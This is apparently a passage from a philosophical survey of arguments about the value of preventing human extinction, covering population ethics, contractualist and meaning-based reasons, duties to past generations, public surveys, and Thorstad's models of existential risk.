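Three further arguments reintroduce the risk. Two of them start from the claim that Okay Present, Great Future is sometimes the better option when there is no risk.

Suppose the great future is certain. We could exchange it for a slightly lower chance of vastly better future lives, with okay lives otherwise, and then make the same kind of trade again. If each trade is an improvement, a one in 1,000 chance of a fantastic future is eventually better than a certain great one, and so better than Great Present, Okay Future. To stop the sequence, a critic has to say that at some point no gain, however large, is worth even the tiniest loss of probability. Wilkinson calls this view timidity and thinks it is absurd.

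Suppose an okay life has value 0, a great life 1 and a fantastic life 2,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic life then has an expected value of 2, twice that of a great life for certain. If the same future people exist either way, the gamble is better for each of them, and present people have okay lives in both cases. A critic who accepts the verdict in the risk-free case must reject ex ante Pareto (the principle that an option is better overall if it is better in prospect for some people and worse for none), deny that people do best with the highest expected well-being, or give up transitivity. Wilkinson shows that the premise about expected well-being can be weakened to allow for some aversion to risk.

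The last argument, from separability, doesn't start from the risk-free verdict. According to Prospect Separability, events our choice cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, make no difference to which option is better. Together with Anonymity and the modest principle that a one-person world is better if that person is better off, this implies that the value of an outcome is a sum over the people in it. Wilkinson then adds the same unrelated, uncertain background value to both options. If future people outnumber present ones by at least 1,001 to one, and the background is uncertain enough, the long shot is now more likely than the sure benefit to reach any given level of total value. By the principle of Stochastic Dominance, that makes the long shot better. By Prospect Separability, the background is irrelevant, so the long shot is also better without it, and a critic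 who denies this must reject one of the four principles.

Wilkinson thinks the implications of denial, taken together, are unacceptable. Someone who already thinks that value depends on which people exist may disagree about Anonymity, and some philosophers will take the cycle of Ann, Dee and Ben as evidence against transitivity. His results also show only that *some* future would be good enough to outweigh the alternative. Whether any choice we actually face involves such a future remains open, and he thinks critics should focus on that question.

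### Which results bear on extinction

As first stated, all six arguments concern the *quality* of future lives, since they work even if the same number of people exist whatever we do. But preventing extinction changes the number of people, so Wilkinson asks what happens to the arguments if the better future must also have more people.

Average-Total-Equality Dominance needs no change, because more people with great lives raise the total and the average and reduce inequality. For the arguments from Anonymity, Same-Number Comparability and separability, he adds a principle called Benign Excellent Addition. If a change is already an improvement, also adding one extremely happy person does not make the result worse than the starting point. The argument from separability now also needs transitivity. The arguments from timidity and ex ante Pareto work once the larger future is shown to be better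 in cases without risk. Neutrality about creating lives is compatible in spirit with this extra principle, which does not imply that the added person makes things *better*. But a thoroughly greedy version of neutrality would reject the principle, because on that version an extra life can cancel the improvement.

These extensions still compare a large, happy future with a smaller, less happy one, whereas extinction would leave no future people at all. If the Okay Future contains no one, the only lives in Great Present are the present people's great ones, so its average is higher than in any world where present people's lives are only okay. Average-Total-Equality Dominance then no longer applies. The argument from Anonymity also fails, because there are no later people whose lives could be better. Separability leads to a sum of values, but as Wilkinson notes, that leaves open whether an extra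 life adds anything to the sum.

His results are therefore strong evidence that we cannot dismiss improvements to later lives just because those lives will belong to different people. They also support policies that lead to a larger and better future over a smaller one. But they do not show that a flourishing future is better than none, so anyone who values human survival for the sake of future lives still needs a premise like Parfit's about the benefit of existing.

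### The asymmetry under risk

Thomas takes the asymmetry seriously and asks what a complete theory that included it would imply. Real choices involve uncertainty, and existing versions of the asymmetry barely addressed risk. Karnofsky raises the alarming possibility that the asymmetry would favour extinction. If bad lives count against a future and good lives count for nothing, then every possible future has only a downside, and a 99% chance of a flourishing civilisation with a 1% chance of an equally large dystopia would be a reason to hope for extinction.

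Thomas avoids this by borrowing Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that *require* an act and reasons that merely *justify* it. Suppose Adam represents the present generation and has a well-being of 10. We could leave him alone, or we could also create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad, at −1. Abel would have a complaint if we created him, whereas nobody would have a complaint if we created no one. But Thomas finds it plausible that Eve's and Cain's good lives can justify creating all three, though they cannot require it.

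A second case separates two versions of the asymmetry. Suppose Eve, Cain and Abel would all have good lives, but creating them would lower Adam's well-being from 10 to 9. On a "hard" view, creating them is wrong, because good new lives cannot justify a loss to people who exist anyway. On a "soft" view, creating them is permissible but not required.

To handle risk, Thomas proposes three principles. First, it doesn't matter in which state of the world a person faces a given pair of results, as long as the probability is the same. Second, within each state, it doesn't matter which people face which pairs. Third, replacing each person with the same number of people who have identical interests changes nothing. He proves that for anyone who accepts all three, the answers for risky choices follow from the answers for choices with certain outcomes.

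He illustrates this with a hard view that also requires us to improve future lives when different people would live them. To choose between two outcomes, add up three things:

- the difference in total well-being for people who exist in both;
- the difference for those who exist in only one, counting an equal number from each side;
- the well-being of any surplus people in the larger outcome, but only if it is negative.

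Under risk, the theory uses expected numbers and expected totals instead of actual ones. With Karnofsky's odds, the surplus people's expected well-being is positive if the dystopia is about as bad as the flourishing civilisation is good, so the theory does not count them for or against survival. If a dystopia were more likely than not, they would count against survival.

Under this theory, when there are three or more options, "ought to choose X over Y" can form a cycle, as when each of three candidates would beat one of the others in an election. Thomas uses methods from voting theory to deal with this problem. He concludes that the asymmetry makes preventing extinction less important, but that we should still make sacrifices to improve the lives of future people in some ways. Under most of these views, a priority would be to make very bad future lives fewer and less bad.

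### Weaker reasons to create good lives

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends longtermism, agrees with Narveson that the total view misses something, because having another child does not make up for letting one drown. But he thinks neutrality is far worse than the total view because it implies that utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, as he writes in *Puzzles for Everyone*.

*Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* proposes a middle way. On this view, we have reason to help existing people both for their sake as individuals and, impersonally, to make the world better. For people who do not yet exist, we have only the impersonal reason, which is weaker. This does not oblige anyone to have children, just as the value of a kidney patient's life does not oblige anyone else to donate a kidney, because people's rights over their own bodies limit what they can be obliged to do, however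 much good it would do.

Parfit considered a similar view, on which benefits to people who exist anyway make an outcome better by more than equal benefits of existing. He rejected it because it can rank outcomes in a circle. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and three people. In each outcome, a different person never exists, and of the other two, one lives to 60 and the other to 80. The lifespans can be assigned so that each outcome is worse than one of the others for the person who exists in both. The view then implies that each outcome is worse than another, even though all three contain the same two lifespans. Chappell can avoid this objection if he treats the extra weight as a feature of our reasons and not of the outcomes. Parfit allowed this kind of priority for Jack.

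Chappell believes that even weak reasons, if there are enough of them, add up to an overwhelming case against extinction. In the donor's choice, if 10¹⁴ lives are to come, her gift has an expected value of 10,000 future lives and 0.8 present ones, compared with two present lives for the nets. Her gift would do more good than the nets even if each future life counted for only one 8,000th of a present one. If only ten billion lives were to come, each would have to count for more than 1.2 present lives for her gift to outweigh the nets, so the nets would be better on any version of Chappell's view.

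The sceptical side of Karnofsky's dialogue suggests that extra lives may matter less after a certain point, so that no number of them could outweigh helping people who already exist. The utilitarian side answers that enough of any benefit can outweigh anything else. Karnofsky doesn't fully agree with either. If he had $1 billion to give away and these were the only arguments for working on existential risk, he would spend some of the money on it, but probably not most.

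## Reasons to prevent extinction other than adding lives

People who see no value in adding happy lives can still think that human extinction would be terrible. Some point to the harm it would do to people alive now, or to how much our own projects depend on later generations. Others believe that humanity is valuable in itself, that it has important work to finish, or that ensuring its survival is something we owe to people who made sacrifices for it.

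Two imaginary cases make these reasons easier to compare. In the *childless ending*, everyone freely decides not to have children, the decision distresses nobody, and the last people die comfortably in old age. In the *small future*, humanity lasts as long as it otherwise would and people live well, but there are never more than 5,000 of them at a time, instead of a possible five trillion. On the total view, the childless ending is a catastrophe, and the small future is hardly better because it contains a billionth of the well-being that a future with five trillion people at a time would.

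### Who could complain

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Rational life and civilisation would disappear.
3. People already alive would suffer or die.
4. People would also suffer psychological trauma.

She accepts only the last two because she judges them by T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by rules that nobody could reasonably reject. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) explain that Scanlon limits the grounds for rejecting a rule in two ways. Impersonal values don't count, so nobody can reject a rule merely because it would let civilisation disappear. Each objection must also come from an individual on their own behalf. Finneron-Burns argues that people who never exist have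 no such objection, because a rule that allows us not to create them places no burden on anyone. In her view, existence is a condition of having interests rather than an interest itself.

Her two remaining reasons count heavily against any extinction that kills eight billion people. But if humanity ends because people stop having children, nobody dies early and nobody grieves, so she has no reason to call that ending wrong. Many people will take this as an objection to her theory.

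Beard and Kaczmarek think contractualists can avoid this result. They adopt Parfit's claim that existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing, and argue that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. On their view, if we choose a future in which a woman never exists, we ignore the interests she would have in the alternative, where she lives well and is glad to be alive. They add that we would surely wrong someone by giving them a life worse than nothing, so a person can have a complaint about a choice that brought them into existence. The comparison is imperfect because the happy person we never create, unlike the miserable person, does not exist to complain. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that their arguments could not force a contractualist to change their mind.

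Finneron-Burns also warns that if possible people could object to not being created, and their objections outweighed our burdens, everything we do would be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to exist may have lower priority than the claims of people who exist anyway. This avoids the problem but limits their argument, because contractualists normally compare complaints one at a time. A trillion low-priority claims therefore need not outweigh one child's claim to a bednet.

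### Successors for our own projects

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people alive now depend on later generations more than they realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their own death in old age. Their lives would be no shorter, but he thinks many of their activities would lose their point. A scientist might see no reason to keep looking for a cancer cure that will take decades to find. He also considers the scenario in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but he expects apathy and despair would spread.

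Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, traces one reason for preventing extinction to Scheffler's account of valuing. On that account, valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and people value a whole way of life with its own culture and history. Knutzen objects that this gives us reason to preserve what we already know but no reason to hope for anything better, so each generation might as well wish for a culture that never changes.

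In the childless ending, nobody minds that there will be no successors, so the argument from despair does not apply. Scheffler has another reason to object to this ending, since he believes that humanity's own value gives us reason to continue the chain of generations.

The argument from despair has limited weight because it treats humanity's survival as an interest of present people. At worst, knowing that humanity was about to end would make eight billion lives worthless, which is roughly as bad as killing everyone. The donor with $10,000 would therefore still do more good by buying nets.

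### Humanity as something worth keeping

Johann Frick, also a contractualist, thinks extinction would be wrong because of what it would mean for humanity as a whole. He believes humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. According to Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Frick compares humanity in this respect to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Anyone who responds properly to such value will be disposed to protect the thing that has it. Frick can want humanity to last without wanting more people, just as someone who loves a cathedral can want it to stand without wanting as many cathedrals as possible.

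On this view, the childless ending is a loss, however content the last generation may be. But Frick hopes humanity will survive "in a flourishing state", and thinks our reason to preserve it would presumably lapse or be outweighed if our descendants' lives were not worth living.

Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree with this account of humanity's value, but they reject Frick's arguments for neutrality about extra lives. One of those arguments, from John Broome, concerns road safety. When planners estimate the benefit of a safer road, they count the people it will save but ignore those people's descendants, whose total well-being will be far greater. Frick takes this as a sign that we are neutral about adding lives. Beard and Kaczmarek think planners ignore the descendants because nobody can tell how well they will live. They point out that neutrality would not justify the practice anyway, since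 planners would still have to count the few descendants whose lives will be bad. They add that people do count effects on future lives when those effects are easier to foresee, as in genetic screening. The screening example is weaker, because it concerns how well people live rather than how many there are.

### Work left undone

In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity has unfinished long-term endeavours. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference, but Knutzen tries to turn it into a reason that others could share.

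Knutzen's main example is science. For most of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people lived in small bands of hunters and gatherers, and relativity and quantum mechanics were discovered only about a century ago. Science also has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, which no generation could reach alone. Knutzen calls the value of completing such a project, or getting closer to doing so, *progress-value*. He contrasts it with *perpetuation-value*, the value of continuing something that has no finishing point. He assumes that art is like this, and cites Picasso's reported remark on visiting the Lascaux cave, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years."

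Knutzen does not count moral goals, such as ending hunger, among the reasons for humanity to continue. If there are people, they should have enough to eat, but that is no reason for there to be people. The chance to learn whether we share the universe with other intelligent beings might be a reason for humanity to continue.

Most scientific progress also makes people better off, but Knutzen thinks finding a single theory of all physical forces would make humanity's history more meaningful even if it benefited no one. He also imagines a choice between a long future in which a small population gets far in science and a shorter one with many more people and more total well-being but less progress. He considers the first more meaningful but does not say which we should choose.

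Someone might object that achievement without benefit is pointless. Knutzen imagines people forming a vast chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, where nobody will ever see it, and agrees that there is no reason to do this. He answers that science differs because people can take part in it and care about its results, and because understanding nature is worthwhile. His answer shows that his view is coherent, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks only well-being matters. He also leaves open how much weight meaning has, and allows that well-being might almost always outweigh it.

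Knutzen argues that the childless ending would be bad today because science is unfinished. If humanity had completed all its projects, or had never begun any, this reason would not apply. He admits that it is implausible as a full account of why extinction is bad, and offers it as one reason among several.

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny argues that Knutzen does not need to accept such limits. Knutzen draws on Susan Wolf's view that a life gains meaning through active engagement in worthwhile projects. Humanity may gain meaning in the same way, and many of its projects can never be finished. Builders can complete Barcelona's Sagrada Família, but there will always be more art to make, and keeping slavery illegal takes continuing effort. A humanity that had never attempted anything worthwhile would also have reason to start, just as a person with a meaningless life does.

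Masny also denies that how long the work takes matters in itself. If billions of people completed science in 50 years, that would plausibly be as meaningful as the same number completing it over 5,000 years. Extinction is then bad for much the same reason as on the total view, because it prevents something good. But there may be a limit to how much good is at stake. Wolf thinks people should want enough meaning in their lives, not necessarily as much as possible. Masny suggests the same may be true of humanity, though he leaves open when its history would be meaningful enough.

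### Debts to the dead

*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (Kaczmarek and Beard, 2020) argues that even a unanimous decision to let humanity die out would wrong the people who "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity", because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a man called Jeff, who needs a new liver through no fault of his own. A stranger, Michael, donates part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. They think common sense recognises that Michael's sacrifice gave Jeff a reason to look after himself. They believe our ancestors' sacrifices likewise give us a reason to keep humanity going.

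Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it would take to realise the full benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that people can betray a trust they never agreed to. Suppose a woman gives her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen. Finneron-Burns thinks they betray no trust. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, respond that the neighbours did have a reason to save the money, though saving it might have been too much to ask of them. A sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and the strength of the duty depends on how much difference we can make, how much we would have to sacrifice, and how far we are already disposed to bear such a burden.

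Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people can benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that many of us owe our existence to those who prevented a nuclear war, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. Our gratitude to these people seems appropriate, even though we cannot be better off than if we had never existed. Kaczmarek and Beard claim only that good future lives would make past sacrifices more worthwhile, not that future people have a right to exist.

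Their conditions limit how much this duty can demand. They say that nobody can owe a greater sacrifice than their benefactor made, and that our duties to the past should roughly fit our own idea of a good life. If nobody wants children, having them might be a greater sacrifice than the dead could reasonably ask, so a childless end to humanity could wrong the dead in one respect and still be permissible. The duty also gives little reason to choose reducing extinction risk over buying bed nets. Many people in the past gave up a great deal to fight disease and poverty, and saving a child from malaria makes those sacrifices more worthwhile too.

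### How many lives humanity's survival is worth

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that even someone sure that human survival is good may need to know exactly how good it is before deciding what priority to give it. Fanciullo doubts that those who appeal to values beyond well-being can say how good it is. He is referring to Frick's view, Scheffler's belief that humanity has value of its own, and Kaczmarek and Beard's argument about the past.

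Suppose everyone in the future would have a life barely worth living. Fanciullo assumes that all these philosophers would prefer this future to extinction. If every life were instead slightly worse than nothing, he thinks they would prefer extinction. If we start with the first future and make the lives slightly bad one at a time, at some point survival stops being better than extinction. On the view that only well-being matters, this happens when the good and bad lives exactly balance.

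If humanity's own value moves the balance point by only one life, it is worth almost nothing. If it moves the point further, Fanciullo sees no principled way to say how far. Suppose each good life counts for 1, each bad life for −1, and humanity's own value is a million. Survival would then be better until 500,000 lives beyond the balance point had changed from good to bad. But there seems to be no reason to choose a million over two million.

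Fanciullo considers the reply that survival and extinction might be incommensurable (in his term, "imprecisely equal"), as Einstein's genius and Bach's may be. But enough bad lives would still make survival worse than extinction, and nobody can say how many that would take.

Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown these views to be false, since humanity might have a definite value that we don't know how to measure. The same difficulty arises in other choices, such as when a city must choose between a museum and a hospital. The city has no formula for comparing art with health, but that does not show that art is worthless.

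The donor does need at least a rough figure, however. If added lives count for nothing, her gift does more good than the nets only if humanity's survival is worth more than 12 billion lives, on top of the eight billion that extinction would take. If her $10,000 lowered the risk by twice as much, the threshold would fall to two billion. If it lowered the risk by two and a half times as much, protecting present people would be enough to do as much good as the nets. A moderate final value can therefore decide close cases, but it cannot make up for a very small effect on the risk.

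### Five thousand people or five trillion

The small future distinguishes these reasons from the total view more clearly than the childless ending does. For each reason, the table shows how far a future with 5,000 people would already satisfy it and what a future with five trillion would add.

| Reason to prevent extinction | With 5,000 people | What five trillion would add |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to present people | Nobody alive today dies early | Nothing |
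| Successors for our projects | Heirs for families and many traditions | Heirs for projects that need many people |
| Humanity's final value | Humanity survives, with its history and culture | Perhaps a richer culture, but hardly a billion times the value |
| Unfinished work | Slow progress in science | Faster progress, until the work is done |
| Debts to the past | Some people benefit from past sacrifices | Many more people benefit |

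Only the last reason clearly keeps getting stronger as the population grows, because every additional good life makes past sacrifices more worthwhile. The limits on what we owe the dead still apply. The other reasons depend partly on population size, since 5,000 people could not run a large particle accelerator. Kaczmarek and Beard also suggest that one person living for two billion years might add less to the value that Frick describes than six billion people living together for 5,000 years. But once there are enough people to sustain a rich culture, another trillion would add little to the strength of these reasons. Someone who relies on them therefore cannot multiply a small reduction in risk by 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ future lives.

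Believers in final value could multiply it by time. Since extinction will come eventually, a reason to prevent it now must be a reason to want it later. If every century of humanity's existence had the same final value, a million years would have 10,000 times the value of one century. The donor's gift would then outweigh the nets if each century were worth only 1.2 million lives, which is much easier to accept than 12 billion for survival as a whole. But final value doesn't have to add up this way. A cathedral that stands for 2,000 years isn't obviously twice as valuable as one that stands for 1,000. Knutzen avoids the problem, because a project with a goal is complete once people reach it.

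### What the public objects to

Most people seem to object to extinction without placing much value on extra lives. In a survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, 78% said that extinction would be bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants averaged 6.0 when asked how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, but only 4.5, just above the midpoint, when asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. Those who thought it does were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22), but finding extinction bad was more strongly correlated with expecting a good future (0.51).

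Their experiments on Parfit's comparison involved 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They then repeated the plain version and the version with a splendid future with 196 Oxford students. Among students who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, 37% agreed with Parfit on the plain version and 77% on the version with a splendid future. In the British and American samples, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to agree with him.

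One version resembles the childless ending, except that nobody chooses it. A catastrophe makes either 80% of people or everyone unable to have children. Among those who read it, 83% in Britain and 92% in the United States ranked no catastrophe best and universal sterility worst. This ranking alone doesn't show that they valued humanity's survival, because universal sterility also deprives more people of children. But nearly half of those British participants and more than a quarter of the Americans thought the step from 80% to everyone was greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80%, although it affects only a quarter as many people. They must have cared about something besides the number of people who became sterile.

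Coleman and colleagues later asked the simpler question of whether extinction within 100 years would be bad. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said yes, as did 70% in China. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Participants considered a painful extinction worse, but on average they thought extinction was bad even without suffering.

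Coleman and colleagues also tested whether people would give extinction more priority if they thought harder about its scale. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. Some participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but those participants gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other current issues than the other participants did. In another experiment with 568 Americans, a short course in expected value did not change people's priorities either. People might well respond like this if their reasons for wanting humanity to survive don't grow stronger with the number of lives at stake, but so might people who don't connect their priorities with their estimates of risk.

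## How long and how good the future can be expected to be

Preventing a catastrophe this century saves less of the future if later catastrophes are likely to cut it short. The estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives assumes that humanity will last about a million years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that we are in great danger now. The case for preventing catastrophe also requires that those lives be good on the whole, and that people today can tell which acts would protect or improve them.

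### Why high risk can make safety worth less

Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, starts from a model that Toby Ord devised. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

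The whole future is worth four centuries if r is 20% and 999 centuries if r is 0.1%. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, a little below 20%.

If someone cuts this century's risk r by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's value v and the chance of later centuries, which are together worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk.

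With r at 20% and f at 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. This adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If r were 2%, the same 10% cut would remove only 0.2 percentage points of risk, but the future it protected would be worth 50 centuries, so the gain would be the same. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century, which is a great deal by ordinary standards but far less than 10¹⁴ lives.

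High risk does lower the value of reducing risk by a fixed amount, because people who escape one catastrophe will probably meet another soon. Reducing a 20% risk by one percentage point adds a twentieth of a century to the expected future, while reducing a 2% risk by the same amount adds half a century. The donor's $10,000 reduces risk by a fixed one in ten billion. At ten billion lives per century, her gift has an expected value of 1,000 lives if the risk is always 0.1% per century, but only five if it is always 20%. Five is still more than the two lives the nets save, but if the one-in-ten-billion estimate were even modestly too high, the nets would save more.

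Thorstad considers whether growth could support the larger claims. If the value of a century rises in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10% cut is worth half of a present century when r is 20%, and 50 when r is 0.2%. If value rises with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction at a fixed speed, the same cut is worth about 60 present centuries at the higher risk and 75 million at the lower. Faster growth makes the cut more valuable, but it also widens the gap between its value at high risk and at low risk. Lowering the risk in every future century also helps less than one might expect. If r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

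### A dangerous period that ends

The main reply is that the risk will not stay high. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but humanity will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries.

Thorstad adds this to the model by letting the risk stay at r for N centuries and then fall permanently to a lower level. Cutting this century's risk then also raises the chance of reaching the safe period. The table shows the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20%.

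| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The cut in risk is worth much more than in the simple model only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

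If the danger is brief, high risk no longer counts against trying to reduce it. In a model with two dangerous centuries followed by a very safe period, cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth most when the risk is about 50% in each dangerous century. People who think the risk is high now can therefore be right that this makes reducing it more important, but only if they also expect the risk to fall greatly afterwards.

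Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad doubts that they have good reason for this optimism. Ord thinks humanity as a whole may acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen. He points out that if a country with 5% of the world's people cared about everyone, it would have only 20 times as many people to protect. Greater unity might therefore make safety up to 20 times as important to governments, which falls well short of the drop in risk that the hypothesis needs.

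Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the economic argument that societies get less out of extra consumption as they grow richer and have more to lose from a disaster, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend optimally, whereas each country would prefer to let others pay for the world's safety.

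Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. However, Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. Thorstad sees no reason to think a colony on Mars would survive an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence that had killed everyone on Earth. Humanity might be safer once it had spread across many star systems, but that would take millennia.

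He leaves out the possibility that artificial intelligence could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage such risks. This is a large gap because such a change could be quick and lasting. It would also make the future depend heavily on what that authority wanted.

### How likely does safety have to be?

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, objects that the hypothesis need not be likely, because even a 1% chance of an enormously valuable future makes the expected value high unless an equally credible possibility cancels it out. Thorstad's table supports this. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but gives 1% credence to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. The 10% cut then has an expected value of about 1.7 centuries, 17 times its value in the simple model, with nearly all of it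 coming from the unlikely case.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure of a constant 0.1% risk a year was at least ten times too high. The paper treats the two estimates as equally credible. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1% a year and 10,000 at 0.01%, so its expected duration is 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give the same duration, and that rate is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

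Thorstad answered in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He argues that 1% is not a modest default, because the versions of the hypothesis that yield the highest values combine four strong claims:

- the risk this century is startlingly high, perhaps 10% to 20%;
- it will drop dramatically within a few centuries;
- the drop will be by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000;
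- the risk will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He might give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and he thinks most strong claims about the distant future also deserve very low probabilities, because so many of them can't be true together. He asks longtermists for evidence that the time of perils is an exception.

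Chappell replies that this scenario is far less credible, and that Thorstad cannot just assume his own starting probabilities are right. Chappell is surely correct that a possibility can be relevant even if it is probably false. Thorstad is also right that the 1% figure needs support. It has some, because people in almost any age will want to prevent extinction and will work to do so, whereas hardly anyone will work towards endless carols. But wanting safety is weak evidence for a 10,000-fold drop in risk.

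The future could also be long if the risk fell more gradually. Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's post, first objected that belief in a very long future requires implausibly tiny risks for later centuries. He withdrew the objection because a risk that falls in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived is enough to make the expected future infinite. Within the next billion years, however, humanity's expected duration is only about 58 centuries if the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven after that and so on. It is about 8,400 centuries if the risk instead goes from one in five to one in seven, one in nine and so on. Nobody knows the rate of decline well enough to choose between these two sequences.

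### Would the future be good?

A long future is worth protecting for the sake of its inhabitants only if their lives go well. In his last book, Parfit wrote that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen remarks that saying they might do so is much weaker than saying they will.

The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better "if there were no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)". In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. A person who is never born therefore avoids pain and loses nothing, so even a happy life with one pinprick is a harm. The obvious objection is that if the absence of pain is good because of the interests of the person who would have suffered, the absence of pleasure should be bad because of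 the interests of the person who would have enjoyed it. Benatar also argues that people overrate how well their lives go. If he is right, human survival could be bad on the total view as well.

Others worry about what humans do to animals, which have always made up the great majority of beings with moral status. Mogensen cites the philosopher Todd May, who argues that we torment so many animals, with so little prospect of stopping, that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable. A pandemic that killed every human would end factory farming, but it would probably leave most wild species alive, with more land to live on. That adds to the case against human survival if most wild animals live well, but if most of them suffer, our extinction might leave more suffering behind and nobody to relieve it. Survival carries a similar risk. *Space settlement and the time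 of perils*, another reply to Thorstad, observes that settling other planets could enormously multiply the suffering of wild animals.

Digital minds could matter more than humans and animals together, because there could be so many of them. Mogensen notes that people may treat them as tools, and that the way we have treated animals gives little reason for optimism. If those minds suffered, total welfare would hardly change even if every human had a pleasant life.

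### One future and several verdicts

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether such a future is good. Mogensen surveys how the value of survival depends on one's *population axiology*, or theory of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The table applies several of the views he covers to an invented future of 100 lives, of which 90 have a well-being of 10 and 10 are terrible, with a well-being of −50.

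| View | What counts | Value of this future |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The sum of well-being | +400 |
| Negative utilitarianism | Only suffering | −500 |
| Critical-level view | Well-being above a fixed level, here 7 | −300 |
| Prioritarianism | Well-being, with extra weight for the worse off (here, double weight below zero) | −100 |
| Average view | The average over all lives in history | Good only if the average so far is below 4 |
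| Perfectionism | Achievements and the development of human abilities | Depends on what these people achieve |
| Conservatism | Keeping existing valuable things | Good if humanity keeps what is valuable about it now |

A small change in the facts can also reverse a verdict. If only five of the 100 lives were terrible, the prioritarian figure would rise to +450 and the critical-level figure to zero. Under negative utilitarianism, survival would still be bad in itself, but it could be the better outcome if humans prevented a greater amount of animal suffering.

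Some people think that happiness adds less and less value as the total grows, up to a limit, while the badness of suffering has no limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes how, on this view, even a minuscule chance of a universe devoted to suffering could make the expected value of human survival negative. Suppose a pleasant civilisation in one solar system is already close to the limit. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as that civilisation is good. Anyone who finds this conclusion about survival absurd has a reason to reject the view, or to distrust calculations that depend on such remote possibilities.

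### Better futures

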